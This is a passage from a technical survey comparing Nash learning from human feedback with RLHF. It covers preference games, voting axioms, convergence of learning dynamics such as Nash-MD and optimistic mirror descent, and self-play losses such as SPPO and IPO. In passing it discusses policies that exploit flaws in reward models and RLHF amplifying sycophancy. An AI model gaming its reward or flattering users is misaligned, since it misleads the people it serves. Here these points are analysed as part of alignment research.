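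Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, find the same pattern in an algorithm that starts at μ and repeatedly moves to the best response. The first step gives the RLHF policy for a reward equal to each response's average payoff against μ. The part of the preferences that this reward can't express affects the algorithm only from the second step on.

### When the game reduces to RLHF

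Without a penalty, Bradley–Terry preferences lead both methods to the same response, as long as the policy can produce any distribution. With a penalty, whether they agree depends on the payoff. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds of P instead of P. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), and the game becomes

[E r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ μ)] − [E r(y′) − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)].

Each player controls only the corresponding bracket, so the players no longer affect each other's choices. Each bracket is the RLHF objective, so each player solves the RLHF problem exactly. Ye et al. and Shi et al. both note this equivalence.

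Koriyama and Liang show that the same happens with any payoff that is a sum of one function of y and another function of y′. They measure how far a payoff is from this form by the largest error of the best approximation by such a sum. When that error is small, the Nash policy is close to an RLHF policy, and they work out the leading correction. They find the same leading correction for a method of their own, in which the model repeatedly replaces its current response x with a new response y, drawn with probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(U(x, y)). Here U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The Nash policy averages the payoff over the opponent's responses and then exponentiates, while the new method exponentiates for each current response and then averages.

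Using log-odds as the payoff would make NLHF a strict generalization of RLHF, but Ye and colleagues use probabilities. They say this is "mostly for historical reasons" and that their analysis would need only slight changes for log-odds. Shi and colleagues remark that Munos and colleagues did not demonstrate an advantage of using the preference itself as the payoff.

One argument for using probabilities instead of log-odds is that log-odds grow without limit as P approaches 1. Estimates of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009 as probabilities but by 2.3 as log-odds. If A won all ten of its recorded comparisons with B, the log-odds in the data are infinite, and a policy trained on them will always produce A no matter how large τ is. According to Shi and colleagues, Azar and others made a similar point about overfitting in 2024 and proposed using the probability itself.

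The two methods are also linked when preferences are not Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons between samples from a policy π reproduces each response's average win rate against π, even if its win probabilities for individual pairs are wrong. The fixed-point equation contains only average win rates against π*. So if someone fits a reward to comparisons between samples from π*, converts it back into win probabilities and uses those as the payoff, the regularized game still has π* as its solution. In the equal cycle, for example, the fitted reward gives the wrong win probability for every pair but correctly predicts that each response wins half the time against the mixture.

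A reward model can therefore lead to the Nash policy when preferences are cyclic, provided that its training data come from that policy. Such data aren't available at the start, and trying to obtain them by retraining the reward model on each new policy's samples can make the policy cycle instead of reaching the equilibrium, as the second section showed.

### Two responses with a known reward

With P as the payoff and a penalty, the methods differ even for two responses. Let A's reward exceed B's by Δr, let μ be uniform, and write β for the penalty weight in RLHF to keep it apart from τ. The log-odds of A are

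(σ(Δr) − 1/2)/τ for the Nash policy and Δr/β for the RLHF policy.

The table gives the probability of A.

| Δr | Labelers who prefer A | Nash, τ = 0.25 | RLHF, β = 0.25 | RLHF, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.82 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.88 | above 0.9999 | 0.998 |

Increasing the reward gap from 2 to 6 raises A's Nash probability only from 0.82 to 0.88. Because σ(Δr) can't exceed 1, the margin can't exceed 1/2. The Nash log-odds therefore can't exceed 1/(2τ), which is 2 here, and A's probability can't exceed 0.881. Under RLHF, the log-odds have no such limit because the reward gap can grow indefinitely.

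Comparing the methods at τ = β exaggerates the difference, because probabilities and rewards have different scales. For small reward gaps, σ(Δr) − 1/2 is close to Δr/4, so τ = 0.25 should be compared with β = 1. The two policies are then nearly the same for reward gaps up to about 1. Koriyama and Liang note more generally that when rewards are small, P is very nearly a sum of a function of y and a function of y′, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the reward gap.

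No single β removes the difference for large gaps. Reward maximization needs a β of about 1.3 to match the Nash policy at Δr = 2, and about 3.0 at Δr = 6. A developer uses one penalty weight for all prompts, so the two methods will differ in how far they let the policy move from the reference policy on each prompt.

This matters for the claim that NLHF better preserves diverse preferences. Suppose a model faces two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under μ. On the first, 99.9% of labelers reject one response as dangerous. On the second, a question of taste, they split 60 to 40. The developer wants the dangerous response to appear no more than once in 10,000 times. RLHF achieves this with β = 0.75, and on the question of taste it then gives the majority's response 63% of the time. NLHF needs τ = 0.054, which gives the majority's response 86% of the time. RLHF stays closer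 to the actual split in this example because NLHF has to lower τ so far to suppress the dangerous response that a modest majority dominates as well.

Saturation helps when the preference model is wrong. A response that exploits a flaw in a reward model may get a very high reward, and an RLHF policy can end up producing almost nothing else. In the game, a flawed preference model can at most predict that a response always wins, which limits how much more likely the response can become at a given τ.

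### Restricted policies

Even without a regularization penalty, RLHF and NLHF can disagree if the policy can't produce every distribution over responses. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. Either method would choose y₂, which beats both of the others. Suppose, though, that the policy must produce y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. It can still produce y₃ every time, or it can produce y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third.

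The mixture has an average reward of (log 9)/3, or about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for y₃. But y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 and y₂ with probability 2/11, so it beats the mixture with probability

2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 2/11 = 50/99.

RLHF picks the mixture and the game picks y₃. The difference again comes from saturation, since the high reward of y₂ counts in full towards the average reward, but its probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1.

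A majority of 50.5% is small, but other numbers make the disagreement larger. If the policy must produce y₁ nine times as often as y₂, and y₂ has a reward of 10, the mixture's average reward is 1.0 and y₃ still beats it 60% of the time. Such a restriction is plausible because a language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so training that makes one response more likely usually changes the probabilities of others too. Munos and colleagues add that a KL penalty can act as a soft version of the restriction by penalizing changes to the ratio between y₁ and y₂.

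Rare bad responses produce the opposite disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which responses that agree with the user usually win but have a lower average reward than the others. Suppose the agreeing responses have a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, while the alternative always has a reward of 0. The agreeing responses win 66% of comparisons, but their average reward is −1.1.

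A Bradley–Terry reward measures how close labelers are to unanimity against a response, not how bad the response is, so this example doesn't show that rewards are better at guarding against rare disasters. If the bad response has a reward of −6, the agreeing responses still win 66% of the time, and their average reward becomes 0.3. Distinguishing −6 from −20 would require knowing whether the bad response wins once in 400 comparisons or twice in a billion. Ordinary preference data can't distinguish these rates, so the average reward here depends mostly on how the reward model extrapolates.

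### Reward models that satisfy majority criteria

When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF may rank responses differently from the majorities, as it does with the colours. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda's rule, which an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward follows, respects unanimous preferences but lacks pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires the rule to return the majorities' ranking whenever they form one without cycles.

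Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works so well despite violating such basic axioms because developers usually collect at most one label for each pair. The recorded share of labelers who prefer y to y′ is then always 0 or 1. The paper proves that, under this assumption, a Bradley–Terry reward satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

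To see why, suppose the data contain one label for every pair of responses. The fitted reward then ranks the responses by their number of wins, which is the number of other responses each one beats. Copeland's voting rule uses the same score. A response that beats every other response has the most wins, so it comes first.

The theorem is correct, but each majority in it is a single person's label. It therefore guarantees only that the reward respects the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. In the colour example, suppose a different random person judges each pair. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 60%. Blue then wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle. The reward is therefore more likely to put red first than blue, although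 blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

More data with one label per pair may not help either. A reward model is a neural network that generalizes between similar prompts, so a thousand similar prompts with one label each can have much the same effect as one prompt with a thousand labels. The network then effectively learns from shares strictly between 0 and 1, and the fit returns to Borda's rule. The result therefore only weakly explains RLHF's practical success.

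Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call Copeland RLHF. Developers collect several labels for each pair, replace them with a single label for the majority's choice, and fit the Bradley–Terry reward to the majority labels. This method puts blue first, because blue now wins both of its comparisons, and it satisfies both axioms for any population, provided there are enough labels to identify the majorities. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it requires many more labelers and much more data, and they say that on current public datasets it is the same as standard RLHF, because each pair has only one label.

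A further difficulty is that rewards that are linear in a response's features may be unable to rank a Condorcet winner first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs to find rewards that respect unanimous preferences and pairwise majority consistency. These conditions don't guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, because pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement if there is a cycle anywhere among the responses. In the paper's counterexample, four responses have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2 and 1.5, and the last is the Condorcet winner. A reward proportional to the feature is highest at one of the extremes, 0 or 2. A second program adds constraints, and the paper proves that any solution to it also ranks the Condorcet winner first.

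A developer who cares only about finding Condorcet winners therefore doesn't need a game. The argument for using one concerns cycles without a Condorcet winner, where these majority criteria let a reward put any response first. Copeland RLHF is also still vulnerable to clones in such cycles. In the previous section's cycle with three versions of A that also form a cycle among themselves, C beats three responses, each version of A beats two, and B beats one. Copeland RLHF gives C the highest reward because A appears three times, while the maximal lottery still gives C a probability of 1/3.

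## Learning dynamics that reach the equilibrium

A language model can write too many responses for linear programming to find the equilibrium, so a policy has to approach it through repeated play. In each round, the policy plays against an opponent and shifts probability towards the responses that win. Whether this reaches the equilibrium depends on the opponent and on whether one keeps the last policy or an average of all of them.

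### Self-play with one policy

Both players in the preference game have the same payoff function, so if they start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule, their policies are identical in every round. One policy can therefore be trained against a copy of itself, whereas a zero-sum game usually needs two learners because the players have different payoff functions.

The standard rule is multiplicative weights, which is a form of online mirror descent:

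π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

P(y ≻ π_t) is the average win rate of response y against the current policy π_t, and η is the step size. The new policy maximizes its win rate against π_t minus 1/η times its KL divergence from π_t, so a small η keeps it close to π_t.

A learner's regret is how much more it would have won by playing the best fixed policy in every round. In self-play, the learner wins half of its comparisons, so its average regret against a fixed policy π is the average of P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 over rounds. This equals P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2, where π̄ is the average policy, which picks one of the past policies at random and samples from it. The average regret is therefore the margin by which the best fixed policy beats π̄. Under a no-regret algorithm, such as multiplicative weights with a suitable step size, this margin shrinks to zero.

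*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the duality gap of π̄ after T rounds by 4√(D/T). This gap is twice that margin. D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy, which is log N for a uniform start over N responses. From a uniform start over three responses, about 1,800 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. From a uniform start over all 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000, the same guarantee takes about 1.7 million rounds.

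### Why the last policy circles

The guarantee covers only the average. In the three-group cycle, the policy itself moves away from the equilibrium.

Write u for the uniform equilibrium and m_t(y) for the margin of y against π_t. Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate doesn't change the update, so π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η m_t(y))/Z_t, where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the three responses gives

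KL(u ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(u ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − (η/3) Σ m_t(y).

The margins sum to zero because the uniform mixture ties with every response. That leaves log Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(η m_t(y)) over responses sampled from π_t. Since exp(z) ≥ 1 + z and the policy's average margin against itself is zero, Z_t is at least 1. So log Z_t ≥ 0, and the KL distance from the equilibrium never falls. It stays the same only if the policy is uniform.

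A step size of 6 makes the movement easy to see:

| Round | A | B | C | KL(u ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.192 | 0.316 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.157 | 0.418 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.182 | 0.607 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 0.091 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.232 |

The policy favours A at first, then C, which beats A, and then begins to move to B, which beats C. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. Each round adds about η²/2 times the variance of the margins to the KL distance.

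Using the average policy instead is easy for three responses but hard for a language model. Sampling from π̄ requires storing every past version of the model and picking one at random for each response. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,800 versions would need about 29 terabytes. Averaging the parameters gives a single model, but its policy isn't the average of the old policies, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters.

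Fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, takes even more compute. In each round it computes a best response to the uniform mixture of all past policies. The mixture converges to the equilibrium, but both training and deployment require samples from every past policy, and finding each best response is a full reinforcement learning problem.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent) so that the last policy converges without needing old versions. The algorithm solves the regularized game from the previous section, and each round has three steps.

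The algorithm first mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−ητ} · μ(y)^{ητ}.

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. If the current policy makes A nine times as likely as B, the reference policy makes them equally likely, and ητ = 1/2, then the mixture makes A three times as likely as B.

Next it computes P(y ≻ π_t^μ), the win rate of each response y against the mixture. The opponent is the current policy moved part of the way back to μ.

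Finally it takes a mirror-descent step, starting from the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the regularized Nash policy. Mixing in μ accounts for the factor 1 − ητ, but it also leaves a term proportional to KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ). The mirror-descent step contributes a term for the result of π* against the mixture. Together these two terms are η times the payoff of π_t^μ against π* in the regularized game, which can't be positive because no policy beats π* there. The argument works because both terms involve the same policy, which is why the opponent is the mixture and not π_t.

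With a constant step size the bound never drops below 2η/τ, so the steps have to shrink. Choosing η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for each response and can change any of them independently. It also assumes exact win rates and an exact solution of each update. The bound depends heavily on τ but not on the number of responses. It guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 after about 1,300 rounds at τ = 0.25, and after 1.25 million at τ = 0.008, the value used in the summarization experiment below.

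Online mirror descent on the regularized game uses the same formula and also starts from π_t^μ, but it computes win rates against π_t. Munos and colleagues cite a proof by Shani and others (2024) that this version's last policy converges, though they warn that such algorithms can oscillate. The speed of convergence depends on the smallest non-zero probability that μ gives any response, which is tiny for a language model.

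We can compare online mirror descent and Nash-MD on the cycle, using the same start and step size as in the table, a uniform μ and τ = 0.1. One round of online mirror descent cuts the KL distance from 0.057 to 0.028. One round of Nash-MD cuts it to 0.012, and a second to 0.0025. The penalty alone stops the drift in this example, and the mixed opponent speeds up convergence. A constant step size works here only because μ happens to be the equilibrium.

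### The policy-gradient version

A language model has no table of probabilities to update, so Munos and colleagues derive a version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG. It draws a prompt x, a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the mixture, and asks the preference model to compare them. It then changes the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))].

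If the bracket is positive, y becomes more likely. Subtracting 1/2 doesn't change the average direction but makes it less noisy.

This version departs from the theorem in several ways. It takes one gradient step per round instead of solving the update exactly, and the weight of μ in the mixture is a separate constant β, not ητ. It also mixes the two policies one token at a time, because normalizing a mixture over all complete responses is infeasible. The two kinds of mixture can give quite different results. Suppose both policies start with "yes" or "no" equally often and agree on how to continue after "yes". After "no", one policy gives two continuations probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. An equal mixture over complete responses starts with "yes" 62.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to continuations on which the policies disagree. The token-by-token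 mixture does so 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

They also test Nash-EMA-PG, which imitates fictitious play by setting the opponent's parameters to an exponential moving average (EMA) of past parameters. This avoids storing old versions but has the problem with averaged parameters described above.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. All of them started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as μ, and trained for 10,000 steps. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table gives win rates for different values of β.

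| Weight β of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, and the 0.125 model beat every other model in the comparison. The four Nash-EMA models had win rates between 32% and 51% against RLHF.

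The decline at high weights is clear, but the evidence that a little mixing beats pure self-play is weaker. The win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. These swings are hard to explain by β alone and too large to be explained by the judge's sampling error. The paper reports one model per setting, so some of the 0.125 model's lead may be due to chance variation between training runs.

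The policy trained only against μ did badly even at beating μ. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model. But it also scored only 0.933 against μ on the training preference model, compared with 0.981 for self-play, even though it was trained to maximize this score. A more likely explanation is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison learns little from further wins. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves too.

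The results also depend on the judge. The training preference model scored self-play at 0.741 against RLHF, a figure that the paper says includes the KL penalties, while PaLM 2 slightly preferred RLHF. PaLM 2's results also contain a cycle, in which one Nash-EMA model beats RLHF, RLHF beats self-play, and self-play beats that Nash-EMA model. Each win rate is about 51%, so the cycle could easily be noise.

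Munos and colleagues say that NLHF and RLHF are difficult to compare fairly, because NLHF uses a preference model and RLHF uses a reward model, and these may differ in quality. Their preference model was correct on about 78% of test comparisons and their reward model on about 76%. They present the experiment as an illustration of how to implement NLHF, not as evidence that it is better than RLHF.

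### Anticipating the opponent

Multiplicative weights circles because it reacts to where the opponent is now, and by the next round the opponent has moved. An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes win rates against the trial policy, and then uses them to take the real step from the original position. Optimistic mirror descent saves the extra evaluation by extrapolating from the previous round:

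π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

Near the uniform equilibrium of the three-group cycle, with a step size of 3, multiplicative weights increases the KL distance to equilibrium by about 8% per round, while the optimistic rule soon reduces it by about 9% per round.

Zhang and colleagues apply the optimistic rule to language models as Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). They drop the KL penalty from the game, arguing that small steps already keep the policy near its starting point, and bound the duality gap of the average policy by 4√D/T. The 1/T rate improves on 1/√T, but the √D can't be right when there are many responses. Suppose one of N responses beats all the others with certainty and the others tie. The theorem's step size is then 1/2, so the winner's log-odds rise by only 1/4 per round. If log N = 100, the winner starts with log-odds of about −100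 and is still at about −50 after 200 rounds. The gap is almost 1, but the formula gives 0.2. The usual proof gives 4D/T, which is consistent with this example. The bound also applies only to the average policy, whereas the implementation returns the last one.

Proximal-point methods compute win rates against the new policy, so π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η m_{t+1}(y))/Z. This is the fixed-point equation of a regularized game with π_t as the reference policy and τ = 1/η. Each round therefore solves an NLHF game and uses the solution as the next round's reference policy.

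The proof that multiplicative weights drifts outwards can be adapted to show that this scheme doesn't. Moving the exponential to the other side and summing over y shows that 1/Z is the average of exp(−η m_{t+1}(y)) under π_{t+1}. This average is at least 1 because π_{t+1} draws with itself, so log Z ≤ 0. A maximal lottery also has a non-negative margin against π_{t+1}, so its KL distance from the policy can't rise. COMAL, which Yixin Liu and others proposed in 2024, uses this scheme to reach the Nash policy of the unpenalized game. It needs an inner loop in every round to solve the regularized game.

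Magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and others, 2023) avoids the inner loop. It adds a pull towards a fixed policy, the "magnet", to each mirror-descent step. With μ as the magnet, it closely resembles online mirror descent on the regularized game and converges to that game's equilibrium if the steps are small enough.

Koriyama and Liang prove a faster convergence rate than Nash-MD's for a related method. In each round, the opponent plays a best response to the current policy, and the policy then takes a mirror-descent step against that opponent. The KL divergence from π* shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η per round. The largest allowed η is 1/s², where s measures how far the payoff, divided by τ, is from a sum of one function of each response. s is at most 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.008, starting from μ, this bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.1 after about 25,000 rounds, compared with 1.25 million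 for Nash-MD. Koriyama and Liang credit Tiapkin and others (2025) with a similar guarantee that depends on the size of the payoffs instead of s. If s is below 1, repeating best responses also converges. In the equal cycle, s is below 1 when τ is above 1/6. When τ is below about 0.1, repeated best responses move away from the equilibrium.

### When the preferences are unknown

All these rates assume that the algorithm can look up the win rate of any response. A learner that has to ask people must also find responses worth asking about. Ye and colleagues studied this problem early on, assuming access to an oracle that solves any estimated game. In their online setting, a main agent learns the policy to deploy, and a second policy, the "enhancer", helps it learn by acting as its opponent. With a fixed dataset, they choose the policy with the best worst case over all preference functions consistent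 with the data. This policy's error falls like 1/√n for n comparisons, multiplied by a term that depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. They concede that this term is probably very large for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models of different sizes.

Sampling from the current policy may not be enough. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), a popular self-play method, needs a number of samples that grows like e^{1/(4τ)}. At τ = 0.01, INPO still has a 95% chance of being far from the equilibrium after 900 million samples. When τ is small, the penalty is weak, and a response's odds can be far higher at the equilibrium than under μ, so the most important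 response may be one that μ almost never produces.

Their remedy, ENPO, adds an explorer policy that looks for responses on which the data collected so far give the least information about the main policy's weaknesses. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. The regret then grows roughly like √T, without the exponential factor, but the number of comparisons in round t grows like t³, reaching about a million in round 100. A variant, BENPO, reduces the growth of the regret to log T but has to solve an estimated game exactly in every round.

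Nan and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simplified form of their method that the theorems don't cover. At the default step size, the simplified method scored slightly below INPO on all four benchmarks. With steps eight times as large and a weaker penalty, INPO scored below the original model, while the simplified method got its best results, including 58% on one version of AlpacaEval, compared with 54% for INPO at its best setting. This suggests that the simplified method is more stable, but not necessarily that it handles cyclic preferences better, because the training preferences came from a reward model, which can't produce cycles.

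### A Markov chain with a different target

Koriyama and Liang's Markov chain repeatedly moves from one response to another that people tend to prefer. Its distance from its stationary distribution also shrinks by a constant factor each round, without a mixture of policies or a special step size. But that distribution is generally not the Nash policy.

The difference can be large. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 65%, 60% and 55%, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If the payoff is the margin divided by τ, and τ is very small, the chain almost always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends a third of its time on each response, whatever the sizes of the majorities. In the example of five people choosing a colour, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, the chain produces green 12% of the time and the regularized Nash policy produces it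 5% of the time, although everyone prefers red to green.

Koriyama and Liang point out that a user who can ask for another answer benefits from always moving to the response that most people prefer to the current one. In the equal cycle, this user needs two responses on average to reach their favourite, compared with three for someone who keeps drawing from the Nash policy.

### The guarantees compared

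| Method | KL penalty in the game? | What converges | Rate after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | No | Average policy | Duality gap of order 1/√T |
| Optimistic mirror descent (ONPO) | No | Average policy | Duality gap of order 1/T |
| Nash-MD | Yes | Last policy | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Yes | Last policy | Constant factor per round, for small steps |
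| Best-response method of Koriyama and Liang | Yes | Last policy | KL shrinks by a factor of 1 + η per round |
| COMAL (proximal point) | Only in the inner games | Last policy | Distance never rises |
| ENPO | Yes | Best policy or mixture of policies | Regret of order √T, up to logarithms |
| BENPO | Yes | Sum of all duality gaps stays small | Sum of order log T |
| Markov chain | Built into the chain | Last distribution, but not to the Nash policy | Constant factor per round |

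The rates for methods other than ENPO and BENPO require exact win rates and either tabular policies or an equivalent freedom to choose any distribution. ENPO allows a restricted set of policies, but that set must be finite and contain almost every mirror-descent update the algorithm might need. BENPO assumes a finite set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one. A neural network trained by gradient steps on sampled responses meets none of these conditions exactly.

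## Self-play loss functions for language models

A language model can't perform the multiplicative-weights update exactly, but it can compute log π(y) exactly for any response y by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. The methods below use log π(y) to turn the update into a loss that gradient descent can reduce on sampled text.

For a fixed prompt, the exact step is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

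where η is the step size (some of the papers below write 1/η for it). Taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The log-ratio on the left-hand side is easy to compute for any candidate policy. The right-hand side has two unknowns. The win rate P(y ≻ π_t) is an average over every response the current policy might generate, and the normalizer Z_t is a sum over all possible responses.

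### Win rates from sibling samples

A simple way to estimate the win rate is to sample several responses to the same prompt from π_t and compare them with one another. Each response's average result against the others is an unbiased estimate of P(y ≻ π_t), because the others are also drawn from π_t. SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, uses this average as the response's reward and trains the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. Z_t is then unnecessary, because the algorithm follows the gradient of the expected reward instead of solving for the new policy. PPO keeps the new policy near π_t by limiting how far each update can move it.

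PPO is hard to run stably on large models and usually needs a second network to predict rewards. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace it with a regression. Their method, SPPO, minimizes

E[(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y) − 1/2))²], with y ~ π_t.

P̂(y) is the average probability that y beats K samples from π_t. The samples include y itself, which counts as a tie and multiplies the estimated margin by (K − 1)/K. The formula replaces log Z_t with η/2, so a response with an average win rate of 1/2 keeps its probability.

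### One SPPO update

Suppose the policy produces four responses to a prompt. The table below shows the preference model's probability that each row response beats each column response. The last column shows SPPO's target log-ratio for η = 2.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | P̂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.625 | +0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.550 | +0.10 |
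| y₃ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.575 | +0.15 |
| y₄ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.50 |

If training reached these targets, y₁ would become e^0.25 = 1.28 times as likely as before, and y₄ would fall to 61% of its old probability. The update uses only each response's average win rate, so it doesn't reflect the cycle among the first three responses. It raises y₁ most, although y₃ beats y₁ 70% of the time. The cycle affects training only in later rounds, because y₃'s win rate against the policy rises as y₁ becomes more common.

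Estimating Z_t from the same four samples gives log Z_t = 1.04, while SPPO uses η/2 = 1. The true value of log Z_t is never below η/2, because the policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2 and the exponential function is convex. The error is small here but grows quickly with η. Wu and colleagues justify η/2 by assuming that a coin flip decides each pair. With many samples, every response then wins half the time, which makes log Z_t equal to η/2 but also leaves the policy nothing to learn.

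The SPPO experiments set η to 1,000. The four targets in the example become 125, 50, 75 and −250, whereas the exact step, with Z_t estimated from the samples, would make y₁ four times as likely and nearly eliminate the other three. That step is almost a best response to π_t, and such steps can make self-play cycle. The SPPO targets are also often unreachable, since a response can't become e^125 times as likely unless its probability started below e^−125. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps therefore determine how far the policy moves.

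The loss still has a sensible gradient at the start of a round, when all log-ratios are zero. It is the same as a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient then, which is the better argument for using η/2. But this argument requires training on representative samples from π_t. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues sample five responses, compare them all using a small preference model, and train only on the two with the highest and lowest average scores. In the example, they would train on y₁ and y₄ and discard y₃, the response that beats y₁.

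### Cancelling the normalizer

Taking the difference between two responses removes Z_t. Write

g(y, y′; ν) = log(π(y)/ν(y)) − log(π(y′)/ν(y′))

for the gap between their log-ratios, measured from a reference policy ν. The exact step then satisfies

g(y, y′; π_t) = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

This trick comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023 for ordinary RLHF. The exact solution of the RLHF objective implies that r(y) equals τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives −log σ(τ g(w, l; μ)) for a winner w and a loser l. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences.

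Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and others proposed in 2024, drops that assumption and minimizes

(g(w, l; μ) − 1/(2τ))².

The target is the same for every pair, but win rates still affect which policy minimizes the loss. Suppose y and y′ are independent draws from the same policy, and let s be +1/2 if the labeler prefers y and −1/2 otherwise. If y wins 60% of its comparisons, s is +1/2 in 60% of its pairs and −1/2 in the rest, so its average is 0.1, which is y's win rate against the policy minus 1/2. Since g is a function of y minus the same function of y′, only these averages affect which policy minimizes the squared error. Fitting g to s/τ therefore gives the same policy as fitting it to the difference in win rates divided by τ. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both g and s, so one can always put the winner first and use +1/(2τ) as the target.

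The original IPO trains on a fixed dataset, so its policy is a best response to the policy that produced the data. Online IPO, which Calandriello and others proposed in 2024, samples both responses from the current policy, needs one comparison per pair, and keeps μ as the reference policy. If training settles on a policy that minimizes the loss on its own samples, that policy satisfies the regularized game's fixed-point equation, so it is the regularized Nash policy. Online IPO keeps sampling as it takes gradient steps. Minimizing the loss completely before collecting new samples would amount to repeated best responses, which can move away from the equilibrium when τ is small. A variant called IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does.

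### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply the same trick to online mirror descent on the regularized game. That step starts from π_t^μ, the geometric mixture of the current policy and μ, so the loss is

(g(w, l; π_t^μ) − η/2)²,

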